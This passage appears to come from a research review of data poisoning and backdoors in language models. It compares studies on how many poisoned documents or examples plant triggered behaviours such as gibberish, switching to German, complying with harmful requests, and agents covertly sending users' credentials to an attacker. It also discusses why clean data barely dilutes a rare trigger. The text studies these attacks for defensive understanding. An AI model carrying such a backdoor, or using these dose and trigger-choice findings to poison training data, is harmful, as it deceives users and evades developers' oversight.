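Trillions of tokens of clean text did not prevent these backdoors from forming, even in the smallest model, which had more than 1,300 tokens per parameter. This makes it less likely that heavy training on clean data protects a model by itself. But the developers used 25,600 documents per trigger, about a hundred times the 250 in the earlier experiment. Even if the minimum grew in full proportion to the corpus beyond 260 billion tokens, an attacker would need only about 3,800 documents in 4 trillion tokens. The attack's success is therefore compatible with every row of the previous table. Distinguishing between the rows would require training models at this scale with a few hundred,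 about a thousand and several thousand poisoned documents. Nobody appears to have published such a test by early December 2026.

The *Gaperon* result is also not a fully independent replication, since members of Souly's team supplied the poisoned texts. Independent repetitions of the main experiment are hard to find. The default model in the Alan Turing Institute's small-scale version is less than a third the size of the smallest model in the original study. The Gaperon developers have released their poisoned models, so researchers can test detection methods on backdoors planted during realistic pretraining.

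### More complex behaviours

Behaviours that take more skill than producing gibberish seem to need much more poison. Hu and colleagues used 2,500 short documents to plant a harmful command. These contained slightly more poisoned text than Souly's 250 longer documents, but the attack succeeded at most 1.4% of the time in the only run at that dose. However, post-training may have weakened that backdoor, whereas the gibberish results were measured without any post-training.

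In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed also seems to depend much more on the behaviour than on the amount of clean data. Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to send a user's credentials to an attacker while appearing to do only the requested work. Across 161 runs, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, as in Souly's experiments. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. In Souly's fine-tuning experiments, fewer than 100 were enough for simpler behaviours. The two studies used different models and training methods, so the complexity of the behaviour may not be the only reason for the difference.

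The effect of a fixed number of poisoned documents can also depend on the clean data around them. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning examples that failed to create a backdoor on their own but did so reliably once the team added clean examples of the same task.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the most direct published caution about extrapolating from the 250-document result to harmful behaviour. It argues that the result makes it more plausible that someone could poison a developer's data, but does not by itself prove that so few documents could make a frontier model steal information. This seems right. Developers have good reason to worry about small numbers of poisoned documents, but the 250 figure was measured for one behaviour and should not serve as a general safety threshold.

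### Whether attacks become easier as models grow

The measurements alone show that attacks did not become noticeably harder as models grew within the tested range, which is a weaker claim than Souly and colleagues' conclusion that attacks become easier with scale. With 250 documents, the three larger models acquired stronger backdoors than the smallest one, but there was no clear trend from 2 to 13 billion parameters. With 500 documents, the difference at the end of training was small and in the opposite direction.

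The stronger conclusion depends on the additional assumption that a larger corpus gives an attacker proportionally more places to plant text. Suppose a developer builds a corpus from a random 1% of all web pages. An attacker would have to publish about 25,000 poisoned pages for 250 of them to be in the corpus. If the next corpus contained 10% of all pages, publishing 2,500 would be enough, provided that the attack still required only 250 in the corpus. If the attack instead required a fixed percentage of the corpus, the number required would rise tenfold to 2,500, and the attacker would still have to publish 25,000 pages.

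The researchers inserted the poison themselves, so their experiment provides no evidence about whether the attack surface grows in proportion to the number of training tokens. Real developers do not select pages at random, and they may become more selective as their models improve. They can also lengthen a training run by repeating good data or adding model-written text, neither of which gives an outsider many new pages to poison. The attack surface probably does grow when a developer collects more of the public web, but there is no reason to expect the growth to be exactly proportional.

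Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited less by the number of documents they could write than by the difficulty of getting any particular document into the training data. It therefore considers the finding somewhat less useful to attackers than to defenders, who can no longer assume that a small number of poisoned documents will be harmless in a very large corpus.

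## How the order and density of poison and later clean data change the effect

Souly and colleagues placed the poison at random points throughout training in all 72 models they trained from scratch, so those models cannot show whether it matters when the poison arrives, how densely it is packed, or how much clean training follows. They studied these questions by resuming training of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They and others have also studied them in fine-tuning, which takes even less compute.

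### Resuming training from a saved checkpoint

Pythia's original training took 143,000 steps. At each step, the model processes a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens in total, and the optimizer then updates the parameters once. The optimizer is the algorithm that decides how far to move each parameter, partly from running averages of earlier steps. Pythia's developers published these averages, known as the optimizer state, along with the parameters at many points in training. Anyone who loads both can continue training almost as if it had never stopped.

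The planted behaviour was the switch from English to German. In most of these experiments, the team started halfway through Pythia's training, at step 71,000, and trained for 100 to 300 steps on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. Since 300 steps are about 0.2% of Pythia's full training, several hundred such experiments take roughly as much compute as one complete run.

This is a good approximation of how a partly trained model reacts to new poison, but it leaves out the long gaps between poisoned documents in a real corpus. Even at the lowest poisoning rate tested, 0.1%, each batch contained about one poisoned sequence, or one every 2.1 million tokens. The 13-billion-parameter models with 250 poisoned documents were trained on roughly 500 times as much clean text per poisoned document, during which the effect of each could fade.

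Starting at different points also changes the learning rate, which can hide an effect of timing. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) used the same method with ordinary documents instead of poison. It repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and replaced about 0.2% of the text sequences. The model's developers had already published a run with the same data in the same order, which served as a nearly perfect matched clean model. In the finished model, early and late insertions had raised the probability of the inserted documents by similar amounts. But intermediate checkpoints showed that documents inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates had kept at most 21% of their peak effect. Early documents are inserted while the learning rate is high and are followed by more training. These two influences apparently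 offset each other, so testing only the finished model would have missed the fading.

Another way to save money is to combine many experiments in one full pretraining run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) did this with several unrelated experiments and two of Zhang's backdoors, one that makes the model write gibberish and one that makes it reveal its prompt. Both triggers had a clear effect, and only on the model trained on the poison. This method keeps the realistic gaps between poisoned documents, but each run tests only one dose and one ordering.

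### Poisoning rate, density and starting point

In the first set of experiments, Souly's team varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% over 300 steps, or about 300 to 15,000 poisoned sequences per run. Every run had the same length, so a lower rate also meant less poison in total. When compared at the point where they had trained on equal numbers of poisoned sequences, the runs had similar attack success rates, even though a run at the lowest rate had by then processed 50 times as much text as one at the highest.

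The team then separately varied the density of poison in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and the frequency of poisoned batches (every step, every second step or every fifth step). For a given density, the model needed about the same number of poisoned sequences whether the poisoned batches were consecutive or had four clean ones between them.

Models trained on batches with a higher density of poison needed more poisoned sequences to reach the same success rate, although they got there in slightly fewer steps. The team hypothesizes that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. All the sequences in a batch contribute to a single update, so the same amount of poison produces fewer updates when it is concentrated in fewer batches.

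| Share of poison in a poisoned batch | Poisoned sequences per batch | Updates from 1,024 poisoned sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 102 | 10 |
| 25% | 256 | 4 |
| 50% | 512 | 2 |

If the hypothesis is right, the updates need not be consecutive, since clean batches between them did not weaken the effect. The team did not test the hypothesis directly. One test could keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and change the batch size.

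Clarke and colleagues varied the batch size in fine-tuning, mixing 500 poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones. No run with a batch size of 16, 32 or 64 learned the backdoor. At 128, one run in three learned it to some extent, and at 256 all three showed at least a trace of it. These results do not fit well with the hypothesis that spreading the poison over more updates strengthens the backdoor, because smaller batches spread it over more updates. Learning the backdoor seemed to require roughly one poisoned example per batch. That cannot be a general requirement, because the gibberish backdoor formed in models that saw a poisoned document only once in a billion tokens, far more text than a batch contains. The number of updates on poisoned data is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

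The drawback of dense batches hardly matters for an outside attacker, because a few hundred documents scattered through a web-scale corpus will almost never land in the same batch.

In a third experiment, Souly's team tested whether more clean training makes a model harder to poison. They took Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens) and trained each on ten batches made up entirely of poisoned sequences. They used the same low learning rate for all three so that differences in learning rate couldn't explain the results. The attack reached a high success rate on every checkpoint after four batches. It needed about the same number of batches with Pythia's original learning rates, though results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

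Training on four times as much clean text beforehand had no visible effect on how easily the model learned this backdoor. But four batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, a very large dose compared with 250 documents. Doses close to the minimum needed might have revealed a small protective effect that this experiment could not detect.

### How later clean training weakens a backdoor

Souly's team continued training models with three different poison mixtures, all with success rates near 100%, on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The success rate fell slowly in all three. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a single figure such as a half-life would not describe how durable these backdoors are. With only three mixtures to compare, the team drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning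 lasts longest.

They also trained the checkpoint saved after 142,000 batches on five fully poisoned batches, then completed the last 995 steps of Pythia's schedule on clean text. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 10 to 100 clean steps removes about as much of the backdoor as going from 100 to 1,000. However, the learning rate is lowest in the final steps of training, so each update changes the model least. The same number of clean steps in the middle of training might have removed more.

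Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after the poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched to German after a similar but wrong trigger. Its accuracy on these near-triggers then quickly recovered to almost 100%, while the real trigger still worked part of the time. The model behaved normally without a trigger throughout, and its scores on eight standard benchmarks ended within one percentage point of the original model's. Early poison may therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but also harder to notice.

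Research on memorisation has found similar forgetting in models trained from scratch. In *Hubble* (2025), a model suite with known texts inserted into the training data, memorisation increased while the inserted texts kept appearing, peaked after the last of them, and then declined. Models trained on the texts only early in the run had memorised them less well by the end than models trained on them late. Both results suggest that the last poisoned documents in a run have more effect than the first, although recalling a passage is not the same as acquiring a triggered behaviour. Random placement ensures that some poison arrives late, which may be one reason the backdoors in the 72 models did not fade before training ended.

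Order had an even stronger effect in fine-tuning. Souly's team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's already trained assistant model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They spread the poison evenly through the data, or put it all at the start or all at the end.

- Even mixing worked best.
- Poison at the start mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed removed the backdoor. After 100,000 of them, the success rate was close to zero.
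- Poison at the end worked with about 100 examples or more if the learning rate stayed constant. It failed if the learning rate fell steadily towards zero, as it does in many training recipes.

The team has no good explanation for one result. With a constant learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough to implant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. The clean examples seem to have made the model harder to poison without completely removing a backdoor it had already learned. With Pythia, by contrast, earlier clean training gave no protection. The team suggests that the path a model takes through training can matter as well as the data it sees.

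### Count against rate in fine-tuning

When poison is evenly mixed into the data, short fine-tuning runs allow a much wider test of whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more. For the Llama model, Souly and colleagues varied the total dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and received a refusal, and filled the rest of the dataset with ordinary instructions. The attack's success rate depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little with the size of the dataset.

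The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. For the switch to German, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. That is 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. For compliance with harmful requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning, so the cause could be the learning rate, the training method or the model.

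Tan, Huang and Li (2025) independently reached a similar number with a subtler attack in *The 'Sure' Trap*. They trained models to answer with a single word of agreement when a harmful request contained a trigger. The poisoned data contained no harmful answers. Above about 50 poisoned examples, the models agreed nearly every time. This held across datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The Llama models often went on to give a harmful answer, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to agree and then stop.

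In the *SilentCall* experiments, Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to steal credentials. This took far more poisoned examples, at least 750 and usually about 1,000. The team varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted a run as successful if the agent issued the malicious command on at least 90% of triggered requests. They report no steady trend when the runs are grouped by the share of poison.

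| Share of poison in the data | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Below 15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15 to 25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25 to 35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35 to 45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45 to 55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55 to 65% | 17 of 20 |
| Above 65% | 4 of 4 |

The success rate rises with the share of poison, apart from one dip that could easily be due to chance. The rise is partly a result of the design. With at most 3,181 clean examples, a run with less than 15% poison had no more than about 560 poisoned examples, which is below the minimum anyway. The sweep shows convincingly that a high share cannot make up for too few examples. It is weaker evidence that 1,000 examples would still be enough among 100,000 clean ones, because the team never tried such a mixture.

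The amount of clean data separately affected how reliably the agents limited the malicious command to requests containing the trigger, so an attacker who wants a hidden backdoor needs clean data. Among successful agents, 31 of 36 issued the command on at most 2% of ordinary requests when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. With 795 clean examples, the typical successful agent issued the command on 94% of ordinary requests.

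### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found an even stronger dependence on clean data, because their poison did nothing without it. They told Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model trained on such output can pick up traits of the model that wrote it. The team fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, with the user's name as the trigger, and the copies never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, 72% of answers to prompts with the trigger name were in German. Answers to prompts with other names, or no name, stayed in English.

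Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the longer training was not the cause. More poison did not produce the effect either, since German answers never exceeded 4% with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest at 30% poison, where the average was 59%, and disappeared when all the data was poisoned. In a second set of runs, the effect again rose and then fell as the share of poison increased, but the average at 30% poison was only 37%, so the location and height of the peak are uncertain.

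The likely explanation is that the clean examples show the model what the trait goes with. In the poisoned data, the number task and the trigger name always appear together, so the model could associate German with either. The task is the more prominent feature and absorbs most of the association, which then has no effect on ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule out the task as the cause and leave the name. The team expressed this idea in a simple regression model:

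L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

L is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, and n꜀ is the number of clean ones. The factor q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, and a is much smaller than c. With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. More clean data barely raises L further, because the number of poisoned examples limits it to 1/(1 + c/nₚ), which is 77% here and 25% with 500 poisoned examples.

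The formula reproduces the general shape of the results but lacks the sharp minimum seen in the experiment. With 100,000 clean examples, the average rate of German answers fell from 18% with 500 poisoned examples to zero with 400. The formula also cannot explain why a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, learned the backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

The kind of clean data matters, as well as the amount. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the effect. In a different experiment, the poison consisted of answers that exploit flaws in how a task is graded, and the trigger was a system prompt asking for such answers. After training on the poison alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of triggered questions. That rose to 15.7% with closely matching clean data and to 9.7% with general instructions.

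The team did not test pretraining and, apart from a small image classifier, studied only fine-tuned models. A pretraining corpus consists almost entirely of text without the trigger, so it probably supplies the contrast automatically. That would fit what Souly's team found, which is that extra clean text made little difference in either direction. The result matters more for someone who tests suspicious examples by training a model on them alone, because examples that seem harmless in that test could still do harm when mixed with other data.

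### How many poisoned examples different behaviours need

Within each of these studies, the number of poisoned examples predicts success better than their share of the data, but the number varies widely from study to study.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Training | Clean data | Poison needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining from scratch | 6 to 260 billion tokens | More than 100 documents; 250 are enough |
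| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German | Resumed pretraining, batches of pure poison | 73 to 298 billion tokens beforehand | About 4,100 sequences |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German | Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total | 50 to 90 examples |
| Tan and colleagues | Agreement with harmful requests | Fine-tuning | 1,000 to 10,000 examples in total | About 50 examples |
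| Clarke and colleagues | German answers learned from number lists | Fine-tuning, ten passes over the data | 100,000 examples | About 500 examples |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden theft of credentials | Fine-tuning, two passes over the data | 795 to 3,181 examples | 750 to 1,000 examples |

Much of this variation probably comes from the behaviour being taught. A model can learn to switch languages or say a word of agreement from a few dozen direct examples, but it needs many more to learn to add a precise malicious command to otherwise correct work, or to pick up a trait that the examples never show openly. Training conditions also matter. The switch to German took fewer than 100 examples in one setting but thousands in another, where the learning rate was low and whole batches were poisoned, which is inefficient. Repetition also makes the counts harder to compare, since 500 examples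 seen ten times amount to 5,000 exposures.

The number of poisoned examples is therefore the better measure of risk when the behaviour and training recipe are fixed and the poison is evenly mixed with plenty of clean data. The evidence is strongest for simple behaviours, where experiments varied the amount of clean data by a factor of 40 or more, and weakest for complex agent behaviours, where they varied it by a factor of four.

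## Why a larger clean dataset dilutes a backdoor so little

Nobody has established why about 250 documents were enough in corpora that differed so much in size. One proposal is that larger models learn more from each poisoned document, which makes up for the extra clean text. Another is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo the planted rule. Both could be true. A good explanation also has to account for why extra clean text does weaken a model's memory of passages repeated in its training data.

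### Whether larger models learn more from each poisoned document

Model size and clean data grew together in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, so fine-tuning experiments with a fixed dataset give more direct evidence about the effect of model size. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned, so large and small models were trained on the same numbers and proportions of poisoned examples.

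The team scored each planted behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose during fine-tuning. They then estimated how this increase varies with the logarithm of the parameter count. The table shows the results after five passes over the data. The last column assumes natural logarithms.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Coefficient | p-value | Expected rise in score for ten times the parameters |
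|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | None | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Bias against a politician | None | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Writing insecure code | The year given in the prompt | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

The trend is weakest, and not statistically significant, for the only behaviour with a trigger. It becomes significant without the Gemma 2 family. Larger Gemma 2 models seemed harder to poison than smaller ones, though this may be because the smallest was unusually easy to poison.

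Bowen and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the general trend. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn anything, or their safety training may be easier to undo. Only the first reason could help explain the gibberish results, because a model fresh from pretraining has had no safety training. The second may account for part of the trend in answering harmful requests, which safety training is meant to prevent, because the trend is steepest there. But the three scores measure different things and are hard to compare.

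Earlier results were also mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples made a model with 3 billion parameters misclassify text more than twice as often as one with 770 million. Bowen and colleagues point out that in another experiment in the same paper, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was less susceptible than the smaller ones.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of different sizes on a fixed amount of text and found a clear trend with size for only one attack, the backdoor that makes a model reveal its prompt. At 604 million parameters, the backdoor revealed slightly less of the prompt than an ordinary handwritten request to an unpoisoned model did. In the larger models it revealed more. Copying a long prompt takes some skill, so the larger models may simply have been better at carrying out the behaviour. The agent backdoor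 planted by Hu and colleagues also worked better in larger models, possibly for the same reason.

Experiments that hold model size fixed give the best evidence that size is not the main explanation. Souly's team varied the clean data a hundredfold when fine-tuning a single Llama model and fourfold in pretraining, and success still depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. Model size did not increase in either case, so it could not have offset the extra clean data. An offset would also have to be very precise to make the learning curves for 500 poisoned documents nearly coincide at four model sizes. It is simpler to suppose that model size and the amount of clean data both have small effects, at least for this backdoor.

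### Why clean text barely opposes a rare trigger

Training changes a model's parameters according to the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would most quickly reduce the loss. Suppose that some parameters affect the output only when the trigger is present. Clean text then has no gradient for them, and only poisoned documents change them. With a simple optimizer and a constant learning rate, the total change is roughly

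total change ≈ learning rate × (poison count / batch size) × average gradient per poisoned document

This expression does not include the size of the corpus. With twenty times as much clean text, the poisoned documents would be farther apart, but their effects would add up to the same total.

A bound from *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), which concerns programs that classify molecules, expresses the same idea in terms of error. Take a clean classifier and add a rule that assigns every input with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. Then

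error on clean data with the rule ≤ error without the rule + P

where P is the probability that a clean example contains the trigger and belongs to a different class. The two classifiers treat all other inputs identically, so the rule can cause new errors only on those examples. If clean data never contains the trigger, P is zero and both classifiers do equally well on it. Adding more such data does nothing to favour the clean one.

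This explanation implies that more clean data should weaken a backdoor if its trigger also occurs in ordinary text. Suppose that a phrase occurs naturally once per billion tokens, and that an attacker publishes 250 documents in which gibberish follows the phrase. In a corpus of 12 billion tokens, gibberish would follow about 95% of the phrase's occurrences (250 of 262). In 260 billion tokens, it would follow only 49% (250 of 510). A model that learned these frequencies accurately would write gibberish about half as often in the second case. An attacker can avoid this dilution by choosing a nonsense string that nobody else uses.

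Clarke and colleagues provide some experimental support from outside pretraining. They trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the classifier still labelled almost every patched digit from 0 to 4 as a 7. In their experiments with number lists, by contrast, removing the trigger name from all the examples eliminated the planted trait, even in mixtures that had produced it more than 90% of the time. Without the name, the poisoned and clean examples had the same kind of prompt, so nothing in the prompt indicated when the model should show the trait.

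The regression model that Clarke and colleagues use to explain their results supports the same conclusion. The regression penalizes changes to the original model, which has the same effect as adding a fixed number of imaginary examples in which the trigger appears without the trait. The poisoned examples have to outweigh these imaginary ones, whose number does not grow with the clean dataset. Poison without a trigger is different because clean text opposes it throughout training. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates the resulting decline in general text quality to the poisoning rate.

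Clean text can still weaken a backdoor a little, however. The backdoor that Souly's team planted in Pythia faded slowly during further training on clean text, even though that text would hardly ever have contained the trigger. A language model uses the same parameters for many purposes, so learning other things can slightly disturb a backdoor.

The optimizer may also help a model learn rare triggers. Clarke and colleagues mostly used AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a parameter that clean text rarely affects can change a lot when a poisoned example arrives. When the team switched to plain gradient descent, training on their number lists no longer created a backdoor. In a second experiment, which used old-fashioned bird names, the models still acquired the trait but showed it with or without the trigger. It is unknown whether the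 optimizer matters as much in pretraining.

### A solvable model of dilution

Seddik and Seddik give a mathematical account of why learning from data might make backdoors cheap. They analyse a classifier small enough to solve exactly:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The input x is a list of numbers, and the sign of f(x) determines its class. The linear term w·x is a weighted sum of those numbers. The quadratic term measures how far x lies along a direction u, forward or backward, and β sets the weight of this term.

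The clean data forms two clouds of points, one per class, with normally distributed noise around each centre. The attacker takes some points from one class, moves each in a fixed direction, called the trigger, and gives them the label of the other class. The poison fraction π is the fraction of that class's points the attacker changes, and the trigger strength α is the distance each one moves. The analysis assumes that the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the two classes, so it would not affect a classifier trained only on clean data.

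A model with frozen features cannot adapt u to the data. Because u is fixed at random in a space with many dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to the trigger, so the quadratic term is of no use and the attack has to rely on the linear term. During training, the poisoned points tilt w towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. At test time, a triggered input lies a distance α along the trigger direction, so the output changes by an amount proportional to πα². To keep this change constant as π falls, the attacker has to increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2).

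A model that learns features can align u with the trigger, so that the quadratic term detects it. Training gives this term a weight β proportional to πα², because the trigger raises the term by α² on the poisoned points. The trigger raises it by the same amount on a test input, so the output changes in proportion to πα⁴. The required trigger strength therefore grows only as π^(−1/4) as π shrinks.

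Suppose the clean data grows until the poison fraction is a twentieth of what it was, close to the 22-fold difference in size between the smallest and largest compute-optimal corpora in Souly and colleagues' suite. The trigger then has to be √20 (about 4.5) times as strong with frozen features, but only 20^(1/4) (about 2.1) times as strong with learned features.

If the attacker keeps the same trigger, α is fixed, and both πα⁴ and πα² fall in proportion to π. Reaching a given success rate then takes a fixed fraction of poison, so the number of poisoned examples has to grow in proportion to the dataset. Seddik and Seddik present their theory as a counterpart to the near-constant number of documents needed to backdoor language models, but their formulas don't fully support this, because the language-model experiments used the same trigger in every corpus. In some of those runs, a lower poisoning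 rate succeeded where a higher one had failed in a model of the same size, which cannot happen in the single-neuron model with a fixed trigger.

A strong trigger can nevertheless hide the effect of dilution for a while. When poison is rare and α is measured relative to the noise in the trigger's direction, the theory gives

attack success rate = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) × E/(4 + E)), with E = πα⁴

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and S measures how well separated the two classes are. The table uses S = 1.5, at which a clean classifier is right 93% of the time. The starting value of E, 400, is arbitrary, and the trigger is the same in every row.

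| Poison fraction | E | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 98% |
| After 20-fold dilution | 20 | 94% |
| After another 20-fold dilution | 1 | 22% |

The first dilution makes almost no difference, but the second ruins the attack. An experiment that covered only the first would seem to show that clean data does not matter. The 250-document result therefore may not hold for much larger corpora, although the theory does not predict where a language model would fall on such a curve.

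The single neuron and the regression of Clarke and colleagues probably give different results on dilution because they use different assumptions about clean data. In the neuron's training data, every clean point has some random displacement along the trigger direction, so each provides a little evidence that this direction should be ignored. In the regression, clean examples contain no trace of the trigger. As the clean data's variation along the trigger direction shrinks towards zero, so does the strength that the neuron requires, at any poison fraction. A rare nonsense string in a text corpus seems closer to this limit. If so, the failure of 100 documents would have to come from something the theory omits, such as too few training updates on poisoned text.

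The formulas also oversimplify the effect of trigger strength. Seddik and Seddik use the same strength, α, in training and at test time. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) fixed the test trigger and varied only the training trigger. In their analysis of linear classifiers, attack success rises to a peak and then declines, because very strong triggers make the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model needs only a small weight on the trigger. They saw the same pattern in ResNet-18, a standard image network. They also found that attacks work best when the trigger lies along directions in which the clean data varies least, which supports the idea that a trigger is easy to learn when it is rare in clean data.

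The theory describes a much simpler system than a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. It covers one neuron, two classes and a trigger that can be made continuously stronger, and it assumes the feature direction is already ideal. When Seddik and Seddik trained the direction as well, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. Their experiments confirmed the two exponents on synthetic data and on data with the statistics of three image collections, but only for poison fractions from 1% to 36%. The rates in the language-model suite were hundreds to thousands of times lower. The theory also describes the end point of training on unlimited data, so it doesn't account for the order of documents, the number of updates or forgetting. A text trigger also has no obvious α. Perhaps larger models represent a rare string more distinctly, which would act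 like a stronger trigger, but nobody has shown this.

### Memorised text does become diluted

The *Hubble* suite shows that extra clean data can substantially weaken what a model learns from a fixed set of documents. Its eight main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with or without inserted texts such as book passages, short biographies and test questions. Each text appeared between 1 and 256 times. Both corpora contained the same texts and the same number of copies of each, so the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

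On nearly all the team's tests, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised a text less well when it trained on the larger corpus with the same number of copies of that text. The finished 1-billion-parameter model showed no measurable memory of texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training.

*Hubble* concludes that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Dilution could affect memorisation without relative frequency being the only factor. If it were the only factor, a model should remember a text with 16 copies in 100 billion tokens about as well as one with 80 copies in 500 billion. The design had no texts with 80 copies, but it had some with 64, which is close.

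With the same number of copies in the 500-billion-token corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model also memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model, and its memorisation was measurable with fewer copies. If the team had increased model size and data together, as Souly's team did, the extra memorisation from size would have partly offset the dilution from more data. The offset explanation is therefore more credible for memorisation than for backdoors, because the backdoor experiments at fixed model size found little dilution to offset.

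### How both results could be true

The explanations in this part are inferences, since no published experiment has compared the two effects in the same models.

The most plausible explanation for the difference is that all the poisoned documents for a gibberish backdoor teach the same simple rule. The gibberish differs each time, so there is little else to learn from them. To reproduce a passage, however, a model has to store a long, specific sequence, and the *Hubble* models had many thousands of these to store. Other text can disturb a detailed memory more easily than it can disturb a simple rule.

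Research on how models store facts gives this some support. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) treats training as allocating a model's limited capacity to whatever reduces the total loss most. In this analysis, a model learns a collection of facts mixed into web text only above a critical share of the data or a critical model size. A backdoor rule should take up much less capacity than thousands of facts, so a model could learn it at a far lower share. But the threshold is still a share of the data, so it could explain why backdoors tolerate more dilution than facts do, though not why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant.

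*Hubble* also trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on many paraphrases recalled personal details better than the one trained on many exact copies. Varied documents can therefore teach the content they share effectively. However, models trained on paraphrased test questions failed to answer the original versions.

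The choice of measure could also exaggerate the contrast. Memorisation tests based on probabilities can detect small changes. For Wikipedia passages, such a test detected memorisation in one model after four copies, while a test of exact reproduction detected none until 16. The perplexity of gibberish stops rising once a backdoor is well established, so it could hide some weakening. But the choice of measure cannot fully explain the contrast, because the two largest models began to form the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents, even with twice as much clean text between those documents.

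Another possibility is that the *Hubble* models had more time to forget between exposures. The table shows the average gap between copies of the same text, or between poisoned documents with the same trigger.

| Inserted material | Smaller corpus | Larger corpus |
|---|---|---|
| *Hubble*, 16 copies | 6.3 billion tokens | 31 billion tokens |
| *Hubble*, 256 copies | 0.4 billion tokens | 2 billion tokens |
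| Gibberish backdoor, 250 documents | 0.05 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens |

Texts with few copies had far longer gaps between copies than the poisoned documents did, so forgetting could explain why dilution weakened memory of them. The gaps for texts with 256 copies are closer to those for the backdoor. If dilution still weakened memory of these texts, spacing would be a poor explanation for why it affects the backdoor so little. Some tests can't show whether it did, because their scores reach the maximum with fewer copies. For example, when the prompt contained most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens recovered the missing details almost perfectly after 16 copies.

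One suite could test all of these ideas by planting backdoors and passages in the same models. Each model would have 1 billion parameters and train on 20, 100 or 500 billion tokens, with between 50 and 500 documents of each kind. The suite could also include an intermediate case, a trigger that always precedes the same long passage, which combines a rare trigger with detailed content. Researchers would measure the probability of the planted text after the trigger throughout training, because this can show differences between models that all reach the maximum score. They would also repeat the largest run with the inserted documents spaced as closely as in a smaller corpus.

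- If a simple shared rule is what resists dilution, the gibberish backdoor would survive in the largest corpus while memory of the fixed passage declined, even with the trigger in front of it.
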